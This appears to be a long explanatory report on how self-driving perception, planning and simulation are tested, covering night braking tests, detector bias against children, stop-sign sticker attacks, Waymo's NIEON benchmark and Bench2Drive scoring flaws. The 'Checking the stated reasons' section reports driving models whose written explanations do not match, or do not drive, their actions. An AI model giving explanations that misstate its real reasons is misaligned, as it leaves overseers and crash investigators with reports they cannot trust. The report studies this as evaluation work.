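accuracy = 1 − (missed objects + false detections) ÷ real objects

Tracking accuracy also falls each time the software confuses one object with another. Separate precision scores measure how closely the software's boxes or positions match the actual objects.

An average of this kind can be high even when the detector makes a dangerous error. Suppose a camera records the school street for ten seconds at ten frames a second, with 20 objects in every frame, so the detector has 2,000 detections to make. If it misses a child in ten consecutive frames and makes no other mistake, its accuracy is 99.5%. Those ten frames last one second, during which a taxi at 25 mph travels 11 metres. Ten misses scattered among the parked cars would give the same accuracy, but the tracking software would probably fill in the missing detections.

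### Darkness, weather and reflective clothing

The simplest experiments make the scene harder to see. Most of the track tests involve automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars, a system that brakes for a pedestrian if the driver hasn't. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes night tests of four cars by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Each car approached at 25 mph on low beams, with no street lighting, while a robotic platform carried an adult mannequin across its path at walking pace. The cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs. In AAA's 2019 night test, earlier versions of the same four models hit it in all 16 runs.

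AAA then dressed the mannequin in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear, and repeated the night test.

| Car | Runs avoided, ordinary clothing | Runs avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

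In the combined results, high-visibility clothing looks harmless or slightly helpful. However, the Accord hit the mannequin in all five of its runs with this clothing, without warning or braking. That result would be weak evidence by itself, because a car that avoids the mannequin 40% of the time would still hit it all five times in about 8% of such tests.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund, had already seen something similar in another Honda. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) ran 167 trials with three small SUVs from the 2023 model year. They varied the street lighting and dressed a mannequin in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. The strips help human drivers because they highlight the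 movement of a walking body.

With street lighting, the Honda CR-V slowed for a mannequin in plain black or white, but it never slowed for the jacket or the strips under any lighting. The Mazda CX-5 responded to the jacket but never to the strips. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its trials, compared with 84% for the Honda and 88% for the Mazda. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as separate fragments instead of a human form. That would fit the results, but it is hard for anyone outside the manufacturers to check. Kidd and Spivey tested only one car of each model and stopped some conditions early when a car kept failing to respond, so the collision rates are rough at best.

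More recent cars still have the problem. ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six current models in the dark, and all of them stopped for an adult in an ordinary warning vest, according to Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*. The failures involved reflective work clothing and children's clothing, according to ADAC's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). n-tv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) describes reactions that came too late or not at all, which a manufacturer testing only with the vest would have missed.

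The performance of pedestrian autobrake in the dark varies widely between models. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that when IIHS introduced its night test in 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. Marginal and poor ratings were also common in IIHS's first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, published in October 2026, but two electric vans earned a good rating for avoiding pedestrians (IIHS, 2026). The poor results therefore seem to reflect what manufacturers chose to build or test more than any limit of the technology.

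Rain and fog are harder to study because testers can't schedule them. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by 4activeSystems, the firm that supplied the test targets, reports that ADAC has used a weather hall where it can repeat the same heavy rain or dense fog for each car. Glare is a problem of contrast. Molloy and McDermid note that cameras cope less well than human eyes when a scene contains both very bright and very dark areas, such as a street facing a low sun. Engineers partly compensate by combining several exposures.

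### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A detector may also detect some people more reliably than others. The best-known study of this, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested eight publicly available pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled each pedestrian by appearance as male or female and as a child or an adult. One of the datasets already had skin-tone labels.

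On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The conference abstract *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the difference as "20.14% higher", meaning 20.14 percentage points, but the miss rate for children was about 85% higher in relative terms. All eight detectors did worse on children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

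The gap between children and adults is proportionally larger in the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the adult rate. PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, less than one and a half times the adult rate. An engineer who chose Faster R-CNN for its low overall miss rate would also be choosing well for children, but the overall rate indicates little about how often a detector misses them. The sample contained 19,524 adults and 591 children, so the adults almost entirely determine the overall rate.

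Li and colleagues think size is a likely reason that children are harder to detect. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also tended to have small bounding boxes. If size were the whole explanation, a child should be as easy to find as a more distant adult who appears equally tall in the image. Comparing such pairs would test this. The practical danger is much the same either way, because a taxi has to detect a child at whatever distance the child is.

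The results for skin tone are less clear. On average, the eight detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned pedestrians, a difference of 0.44 percentage points. This replaces the figure in the study's first draft, widely repeated in the press in 2023, that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often by about 7.5 points. Results varied between detectors. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but not significantly. All of these results come from one American dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so they are weak evidence about skin tone in general.

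The detectors performed worse at night for all groups, missing 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults, compared with 41.3% and 18.8% by day. They missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night, but the two rates were almost equal by day. The night-time figures for children are uncertain because the main night-time dataset contained only 68 children.

### Signs made to mislead

Perception can also fail because somebody has deliberately altered a sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A sign classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving vehicle, though a person would still have recognised the sign. The researchers attacked their own classifier and no car made a driving decision, although the result became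 famous as evidence that a few stickers could fool a self-driving car.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks of this kind on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system. Most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. The researchers attribute much of this to the way many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it.

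That memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car and easier to make the car register a sign that doesn't exist. An attacker hiding a sign has to fool the system for the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after one correct reading, whereas a brief success may be enough to create a false one. Scoring attacks by the percentage of frames they fool therefore overstates the success of the first kind and understates that of the second, for much the same reason that average accuracy was misleading about the child.

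These attacks also require someone to deliberately try to cause harm. The reflective strips in the IIHS tests involved no attacker, since people wear such strips to be seen.

### Weighing an error by its effect on the driving

If errors differ so much in importance, one remedy is to score each of them by what it does to the vehicle's decision.

Suppose the taxi is travelling at 25 mph with ten objects in view. Detector A misses only a parked van on the far side of the street, while Detector B misses only a child standing in the taxi's lane, 20 metres ahead. Neither reports an object that isn't there, so both have an accuracy of 90%.

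*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) used a braking rule in its experiments that can be applied to each detector's list of objects. The rule applies only to objects that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the vehicle, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop two metres short of the most urgent one. With detector A's list, the taxi has 18 metres in which to stop and needs to brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. With detector B's list, the corridor appears empty and the taxi keeps its speed. If detector B finds the child one second later, the taxi will need to brake at about 9.2 metres per second squared, close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

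Planner-based scores capture this difference. Researchers run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two plans diverge. Pham Cong and Luong describe an early example, PKL, which uses a learned planner. Detector A's error would hardly change the plan, so it would receive almost no penalty, while detector B's would receive a large one. Task-aware risk estimation starts with a perception failure that is already known and estimates how much danger it poses to the vehicle's intended path.

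Volk and colleagues built a safety metric that needs no planner. It starts from the CLEAR scores but requires a closer fit for objects near the vehicle. It then predicts where road users will be over slightly more than the time the vehicle needs to brake to a stop. An undetected object counts as safety-critical if it would come closer than a minimum safe distance in that period. For each such object, the metric estimates the speed and type of the hypothetical collision and applies a penalty factor of 0.9 for a crash with almost no effect, 0.75 for likely minor injuries, 0.5 for likely serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. It also accounts for detection time. Detector A would keep nearly all of its score, while detector B would lose half or all of its score.

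The factors are judgements, and someone could reasonably choose others. They also apply only to missed objects. A phantom object that makes the vehicle brake hard in traffic could cause a rear-end collision, but it lowers the score only as much as any other false detection.

Planner-based scores have a different weakness because they depend on the planner. Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception could help one planner and harm another. A company that replaces its planner would have to score its perception again, and a miss that was harmless on the recorded street might be fatal on another. Ordinary miss rates, broken down by distance and object type, are therefore still worth keeping.

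The same researchers also tested whether better detection leads to better decisions. They ran a detector on driving images at low and high resolution, passed both sets of results to the same braking rule or planner, and compared the decisions. The higher resolution usually made no difference. In one set of tests with the braking rule, it changed the quality of the decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Where the higher resolution did change the quality, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset and planner.

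In one of their examples, the detector missed a bus at low resolution, but the bus was standing outside the vehicle's path and the vehicle rightly kept its speed. At high resolution, the detector found the bus but placed it inside the path, and the vehicle braked hard unnecessarily. The higher resolution had improved detection by the usual measures but made the driving worse.

The result undermines the assumption that a higher detection score implies safer braking, but it doesn't mean that engineers should prefer worse detectors. The experiment evaluated single decisions on recorded scenes, and a real vehicle would capture another image of the bus a fraction of a second later. The system also had to estimate distance from one camera, which makes this kind of mistake more likely than it would be with lidar.

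### Asking in advance what could go wrong

Experimenters can test only the conditions they think of. To identify these more systematically, safety engineers use HAZOP, a structured hazard analysis that the chemical industry developed for pipework. Analysts applied guidewords such as "more" and "less" to the volume or pressure of each flow through a pipe and considered what would follow. Molloy and McDermid adapted the method to perception, where the flow is information. With their basic prompts, analysts consider what happens if a function is absent when the vehicle needs it, present when it shouldn't be, or wrong.

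Applied to one entry in the taxi's world model, a child beside an open car door, the analysis might look like this.

| Fault in the output | What the taxi would do |
|---|---|
| Missing | Pass at normal speed |
| Half a second late | Start braking 5.6 metres closer to the child, at 25 mph |
| Wrong class (litter bin) | Predict that the child will stay still |
| Wrong position (too far from the lane) | Leave too little room |
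| Present when no child is there | Brake without cause, with traffic behind |

Molloy and McDermid call a serious mismatch between the world model and reality a "hazardous internal system state". Some mismatch is unavoidable because sensors and software take time to process what is happening, so the model always lags slightly behind reality. The analysis has to establish how much mismatch is tolerable.

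The answers then become requirements that a laboratory can test. If the taxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared and takes half a second to detect the child and respond, it needs about 18 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 8 metres from 15 mph. Testers would therefore need the miss rate for children at those distances, in low sun and with half the body behind a car door, rather than an average over all pedestrians and distances.

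HAZOP is still limited by the analysts' imagination. A team in Sweden could have worked through every guideword without thinking of a kangaroo. Learned software is also hard to analyse because there is no full specification to check it against. A network may give a 93% probability that an object is a pedestrian, but Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures are often unreliable and tend to be too high for things that were rare in the training data.

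### From the laboratory to the road

These results don't directly give the chance that a driverless taxi will miss a child. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested are public research models, although one of them extends a family that the Apollo driving system has used. The detectors worked from single images, whereas a deployed vehicle's cameras capture the same child many times a second. Those frames aren't independent, because a child who is too small or too dark to detect in one will probably be so in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed 44% of children would miss the same child in five consecutive frames less than 2% of the time, but the true figure could be far higher.

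The datasets also leave out many difficult driving situations. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, which excludes cases such as a child partly hidden between two parked cars. They could classify 277 images as rainy and 3,800 as without rain, and had too few with fog or snow to analyse. Pham Cong and Luong's main nuScenes tests included no scenes at night or in rain. They later repeated the braking test on a larger set. Because of these gaps, the published miss rates may be too low.

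A deployed ADS can also use lidar and radar where its cameras do badly. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less. Because photographs contain no lidar or radar data, outside researchers can't use these image collections to measure what a vehicle with all three sensors would miss.

Extra sensors don't guarantee that a vehicle will avoid a pedestrian either. Two of the three SUVs that Kidd and Spivey tested had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that performed poorly had radar and still kept hitting the mannequin. The software has to decide how to respond when one sensor registers something that another doesn't recognise as a person.

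Track tests are closer to reality because they use a complete car, and their results agree with crash records in one important respect. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the pedestrian crash rate by 27% overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), but Kidd and Spivey note no benefit on unlit roads at night. Tests that use a standard mannequin are also narrow. Kidd and Spivey worry that manufacturers may tune their software to recognise the mannequin and that the software will then do less well with real people, so they recommend that testing organisations vary the mannequin's clothing.

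Testing a complete car also makes it harder to tell which part failed. When AAA tested the Tesla Model 3 in daylight with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver in all five runs, at least 23 metres from the mannequin, but never braked automatically. In three runs, the car slowed slightly when the driver lifted off the accelerator, which was enough to avoid contact by 22 centimetres or less. In the other two, it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h, although its perception system had evidently detected something in good time.

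## Simulation and scenario tests of driving decisions

AAA's track test could not show why a Tesla failed to brake after warning its driver about the mannequin. In a simulator, engineers can isolate that kind of failure by giving the planner an accurate list of objects, and a bad decision injures nobody.

### Building a scenario

A scenario test needs a road layout, other road users, parameters that vary from run to run, and a test oracle, the rule or judge that determines whether the vehicle behaved correctly. On the school street, the layout is two lanes with a queue of five stopped cars. The other road users are a child who runs out between two of the cars and a cyclist coming the other way. The simplest oracle is a rule that the taxi must not touch anyone.

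Four gaps between the cars, five running speeds, ten moments at which the child starts to run and ten positions for the cyclist make 2,000 versions of the scenario, and six lighting conditions raise the total to 12,000. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) says that Waymo's engineers deal with this "parameter explosion" by choosing representative cases. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it probably makes no difference whether the road has two lanes or five in that direction. Parked cars that hide the driveway do matter, so the engineers vary them.

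### Replay and closed-loop tests

The cheapest tests replay recorded traffic. Engineers give the planner data from each moment of a real drive and measure how closely its proposed path matches the human driver's. The planner's choices don't affect what happens next, because each moment comes from the recording.

Suppose a human drove past the queue with a metre and a half to spare, and the taxi's planner tends to steer slightly towards parked cars. Every half-second, it proposes a path that ends 10 centimetres closer to them. In replay, the recording puts the taxi back in the human's position each time, so the error never exceeds 10 centimetres and the planner gets an excellent score. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and after five seconds the taxi has drifted a metre and is close enough to hit an opening door.

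Replay can also penalise good driving. If the human passed the queue at 25 mph, a planner that slows to 15 mph ends up further from the recorded path than one that repeats the human's mistake.

Some popular tests fall between the two. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes NAVSIM, which takes a single path from the planner and follows it for four seconds while the other road users keep to their recorded movements. The planner cannot revise its path. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the scene responds to the vehicle at every step, but the streets and traffic are artificial.

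### Looking for failures

One way to find bad decisions is to simulate ordinary traffic and wait for crashes. This gives a crash rate that is easy to interpret, but it takes a very large number of simulated drives. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a driving model crashed about once in every six million attempts to drive 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway in realistic traffic. Estimating that rate to within about 30% took 190 million attempts.

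A faster method is to search for scenarios that cause crashes. The same researchers trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest the one under test, and rewarded it only when that vehicle crashed. In one of the resulting crashes, which an engineer might never have thought to script, a car cut in from the right and made the test vehicle brake. The braking opened a space for a second car, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused a collision.

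A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. It may also find crashes that no driver could have avoided, so Seyam and colleagues discarded attacks that left no escape. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo's main scenario tests do not use this method because a search adapts to the weaknesses of the software it is testing. Two releases would therefore face different scenarios, and their scores would be hard to compare.

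Testers can also change a detail that should make no difference and check that the decision stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If the taxi slows to 15 mph beside a queue of grey cars, it should do the same when the cars are red. This is useful because testers don't have to know the right speed, only that the colour shouldn't affect it. Kidd and Spivey's clothing trials follow similar logic, since a car should avoid hitting a pedestrian whether or not they are wearing a reflective jacket.

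Driving models can fail such tests. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites experiments on Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia driving model that writes a reason for each action. Small changes to the camera images altered the model's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same.

However, a planner that drives past the queue at 25 mph whatever the colour of the cars would pass the test, because it makes the same wrong decision each time. The testers must also decide which details are irrelevant. A ball rolling across the road poses almost no danger to a taxi, but a good driver slows down because a child may follow it.

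### Making rare crashes common

Feng and colleagues' main contribution was to combine the speed of a search with the meaningful crash rate of ordinary traffic. In their test environment, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a much higher probability than a real driver would. The researchers then correct for this by giving each crash a weight:

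weight = probability of the other vehicles' manoeuvres in real traffic ÷ their probability in the test

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all crashes ÷ number of tests

Suppose real drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 100,000 times, but the test environment makes them do it once in 100. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash, so five such crashes in 1,000 tests give an estimated crash rate of 0.005 ÷ 1,000, or five in a million. The full calculation also adjusts for the moments when the driver could have cut in but didn't. This technique, called importance sampling, is much older than automated driving.

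The difficult part is deciding which manoeuvre to make more likely, and when. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, works poorly here because almost nothing in ordinary driving bears on whether a crash will happen. The researchers therefore discarded every moment without a meaningful chance of a crash within about the next second and joined the remaining moments together. In the crash-search experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, whereas one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes.

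On the two-lane highway, the trained environment produced a crash about once in 310 tests. The researchers weighted each crash, on average, as roughly one twenty-thousandth of a crash, and the estimated crash rate agreed with the one from ordinary simulated traffic. They needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. They also drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million by ordinary sampling.

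Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic. How closely that matches the rate on real roads depends on how well the traffic model represents real drivers. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, cut-in crashes should count for twice as much. Reweighting also can't account for events the model leaves out. The study concentrated on surrounding vehicles and road shapes, so its crash rates don't cover a child running out of a queue or a camera facing low sun.

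### Comparison with an attentive driver

Some crashes are unavoidable, so even an unbiased crash rate doesn't show whether better driving would have prevented a particular crash. Waymo therefore compares its software with NIEON, a simulated human driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict, in the same situation. Engineers fitted the model's response times to recordings of people who were watching the road when something surprising happened. The model reacts sooner when the danger develops more abruptly.

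Waymo uses NIEON as the benchmark in its collision avoidance tests, which cover conflicts that another road user starts. Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The scenarios included a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry and a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk. Engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, and in each group the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met both requirements, but they don't give the avoidance rates.

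Published rates come from a smaller study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of driving around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. In 16 cases, the software had to act urgently because of what someone else did.

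| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in avoidance is two crashes, both at intersections, so the percentages would be uncertain even if the simulation were perfect. The injury results are more persuasive, because Waymo's software did better in every case where either driver still crashed. Scanlon and colleagues say this was mainly because it reacted earlier.

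NIEON takes over only once the conflict has begun, starting from the speed and position that Waymo's software has already chosen. In one reconstructed crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. Starting from that higher speed, NIEON could not slow down in time and had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver. The model behind Waymo's 14 mph estimate for Santa Monica may also leave out how a human would have approached the conflict.

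That omission matters because how a car drives before an emergency often determines whether it crashes. Of the 36 avoidable crashes in which Waymo's software had to respond to someone else, it avoided 20 through ordinary caution, such as slowing early, before any emergency developed, and the comparison with NIEON leaves out all 20. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, made a similar point to Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) when he said that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

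Waymo also chose the scenarios, the reference model and the response time that sets the standard. Some of those choices made the test harder. The reference model, NIEON, has no lapses of attention, and it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best result, which no human could do. Waymo also sets a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. But outsiders can't tell from a pass how many difficult scenarios the library lacks. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from its own road testing, 106 were of kinds the library didn't cover, and it added scenarios for them.

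These tests examine only how the software responds to other people's mistakes. In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), Koopman welcomes NIEON as a standard but argues that a safe vehicle must also avoid blunders that a human would be unlikely to make. The Austin school-bus violations were such blunders. Nobody else did anything surprising, so a collision avoidance test would have had no conflict to start from. Waymo also uses other methods to look for such failures, including simulations of ordinary driving, but they evidently did not prevent these violations.

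The company has since developed a broader reference model, ReD, with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) describes it as a driver who anticipates risks, updates beliefs about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving. This should help with the approach-speed problem. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that a reference driver has to be careful, meaning aware of risk in time, as well as competent in an emergency, and NIEON represents only the emergency. However, the preprint behind the new model, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), compares it with human behaviour in only three kinds of conflict, all between vehicles. Waymo has released research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test how the model would approach a queue outside a school.

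### How well research planners drive

Academic researchers mostly compare planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. Its success rate is the share of routes that a planner completes in time without an infraction. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each collision, red-light violation or departure from the road. If the factor for a collision were 0.6, a planner that hit a car and then finished the route would score 60 out of 100, while one that stopped safely halfway would score 50.

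*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of about 72% and a driving score of 87, the best results on the benchmark when the paper appeared in March 2026. Its system extends TF++, an end-to-end planner, with a component that combines images and language. The other planners in the table, listed in the September 2026 survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, use language models more directly.

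| Planner | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|
| TF++ with added component | 72.0% |
| AutoVLA | 57.7% |
| SpaceDrive+ | 55.1% |
| MindDrive | 55.1% |
| ORION | 54.6% |
| ReCogDrive | 45.5% |
| MindDriver | 39.6% |

Each Bench2Drive route deliberately includes a hazard, so failing more than a quarter of them is less serious than failing the same share of ordinary taxi trips. The benchmark is easy in other respects, because the routes are only about 150 metres long and the planners have usually trained in the same virtual towns. *BLUE* (2026) describes newer tests that address these problems, including Longest6 v2, which has longer routes, and Fail2Drive, which pairs 100 standard routes with 100 rare and difficult ones.

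The scores may not measure the planner's own driving either. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the planner's steering and aims for the next point on the route. When they disabled this behaviour on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, one of the best-known end-to-end planners, fell from 53 to 20, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD, another well-known planner, was unaffected. They also tested a planner that used no sensor data and drove towards the next route point at 11 mph. Under the default settings, it scored 49, within five points of both UniAD and VAD.

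Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues didn't repeat the steering experiment on the newer planners in the table. But if a vehicle that can't see gets nearly the same score as two prominent research systems, a gap of a few points between planners is weak evidence that one drives better than the other.

### Checking the stated reasons

Many of the language-model planners write a short explanation before they choose a path. On the school street, it might read "slow down because a child is beside an open door". The explanation would be very useful to an investigator if it was the actual reason for the manoeuvre.

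The simplest check is whether the vehicle's explanation matches its driving. If the explanation describes slowing down but the vehicle accelerates, either the explanation or the driving is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a study that compared the objects and actions in Alpamayo-R1's explanations with the real scene and the vehicle's movement.

A driving model can predict paths accurately and still give reasons that don't fit its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared several ways of training such models on recorded driving. The models whose predicted paths were closest to the real ones were among the most likely to give mismatched reasons. A version trained for consistency was much more consistent, and its path error rose by only about 5%. Another language model, Google's Gemini, judged the consistency, so the scores include any mistakes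 it made.

A matching explanation may still have had no influence on the path. The taxi might slow down because the cars are close together, but output a plausible sentence about a child. Testing for this requires an intervention. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes editing the text to see whether the path changes, and removing the object the text mentions from the image to see whether both the text and the path change. If the taxi slows down exactly as before when the child is removed, she was probably not the reason. According to the paper, existing driving evaluations don't directly test the link between the text and the path.

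Until such tests become routine, an investigator should check a planner's explanation against the vehicle's other records, because in the Alpamayo-R1 experiments the action changed without a change in the explanation.

### Why crashes are easier to score

A simulator can detect a collision automatically because contact between two objects is unambiguous. Most other bad driving is less clearly defined, and software testers call the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct behaviour the oracle problem. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) describes this problem as unsolved and questions whether the usual automatic measure is a meaningful way to assess safety.

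The number of simulated collisions can be a misleading measure of caution. In one group of Waymo's pedestrian scenarios, a new software release braked harder and earlier than the previous release, which had braked lightly and passed close to the person, but the new release had more simulated collisions. Kusano and colleagues examined the cases, judged the new behaviour more conservative and accepted it, since it still met the standard against NIEON. That seems reasonable, but it relied on the judgement of people who worked for the company whose software was under test.

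Some laws are easy to turn into an oracle. For example, a program can check whether the taxi crossed a stop line on red or exceeded 15 mph. Checking whether the taxi showed appropriate caution, which was NHTSA's question about Santa Monica, is harder because someone must first specify how much caution is appropriate near a queue of parents' cars.

Rude driving is even harder to test for. A taxi that edges into a gap and forces a cyclist to brake has not touched anyone and may not have broken any law. Testers could set a limit on how hard the cyclist has to brake, but people in dense traffic constantly put mild pressure on each other, and a vehicle that never did so might wait at a junction for ten minutes. Unfair driving may not be visible in any single run. If the taxi habitually protects its passenger by moving closer to cyclists, testers would need to compare many runs and decide how the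 risk should have been shared.

Even a well-defined measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Bench2Drive's comfort score, meant to capture smooth driving, checks each one-second segment of a route for sharp acceleration or turning, so every second a vehicle is stuck counts as perfectly comfortable. Across eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected several errors and scored comfort per metre driven, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

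Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, note that most virtual tests still centre on avoiding collisions, and propose a framework that would assess good driving more broadly. The focus on collisions is partly practical, since developers can agree on what a collision is without first agreeing on what counts as considerate driving.

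### From the simulator to the road

All these methods depend on simulated people behaving like real ones. Researchers usually use statistics to judge whether they do. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse defines a human-like simulated driver as one that blends in with real traffic. This is a sensible goal for ordinary driving. But because most traffic is uneventful, a simulated driver could blend in almost all the time and still behave unrealistically in the second before a crash.

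A driver model trained on real behaviour may still drive unrealistically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a model on 3,279 real highway lane changes, then tested it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. More recent models may do much better, but this result shows why their realism needs to be checked.

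Learned world simulators now also generate the surroundings. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. In one example, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the vehicle avoids a car going the wrong way. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the new model can simulate situations Waymo's vehicles have never encountered, whereas older simulations depend on data the fleet has recorded.

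Generative models are useful for testing rare dangers because they can simulate events that were never recorded, but this also makes the results harder to verify. If the model generates a child running out from behind an SUV, engineers have no recording of the same event to compare it with. The software might detect the simulated child slightly more easily than a real one, which would make the test too lenient in the cases where road data is scarcest.

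The most detailed published check of a company's simulator comes from Waymo's collision avoidance tests. Before each launch of a driverless service, engineers reproduce about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. They require the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. In most runs, the simulated vehicle must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, meaning it has slowed no more than the real one. The simulator can therefore pass if it overstates the risk of collision, which is sensible for a safety test.

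However, seventy is a small number next to 13,000. The track tests also use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists so that a collision does no harm, so the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle lack this check. Waymo ran the whole set about ten times with the same software and got nearly identical scores. The simulator's results are therefore repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

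When a test driver takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise, a prediction that can never be checked directly. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* to count contacts that the driver may have prevented. The company's 2019 record, covering 6.1 million miles, contained 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

A stronger test would be for a company to predict how many contacts its vehicles will have in a new city before launching there, then compare the prediction with the actual number. Waymo can't make that prediction from its 13,000 scenarios because it doesn't weight them by how often each would occur on the road.

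## Formal safety rules and monitors that check the vehicle as it drives

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, wrote a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and proved mathematically that a vehicle obeying them would not cause certain crashes. They argued for this kind of evidence because a simulator that accurately predicts one planner's crashes can still be wrong about the next version. For example, the new version might make an odd manoeuvre once in a hundred million times, and human drivers who see it might get confused and crash. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, those crashes won't appear in the simulation.

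### The safe following distance

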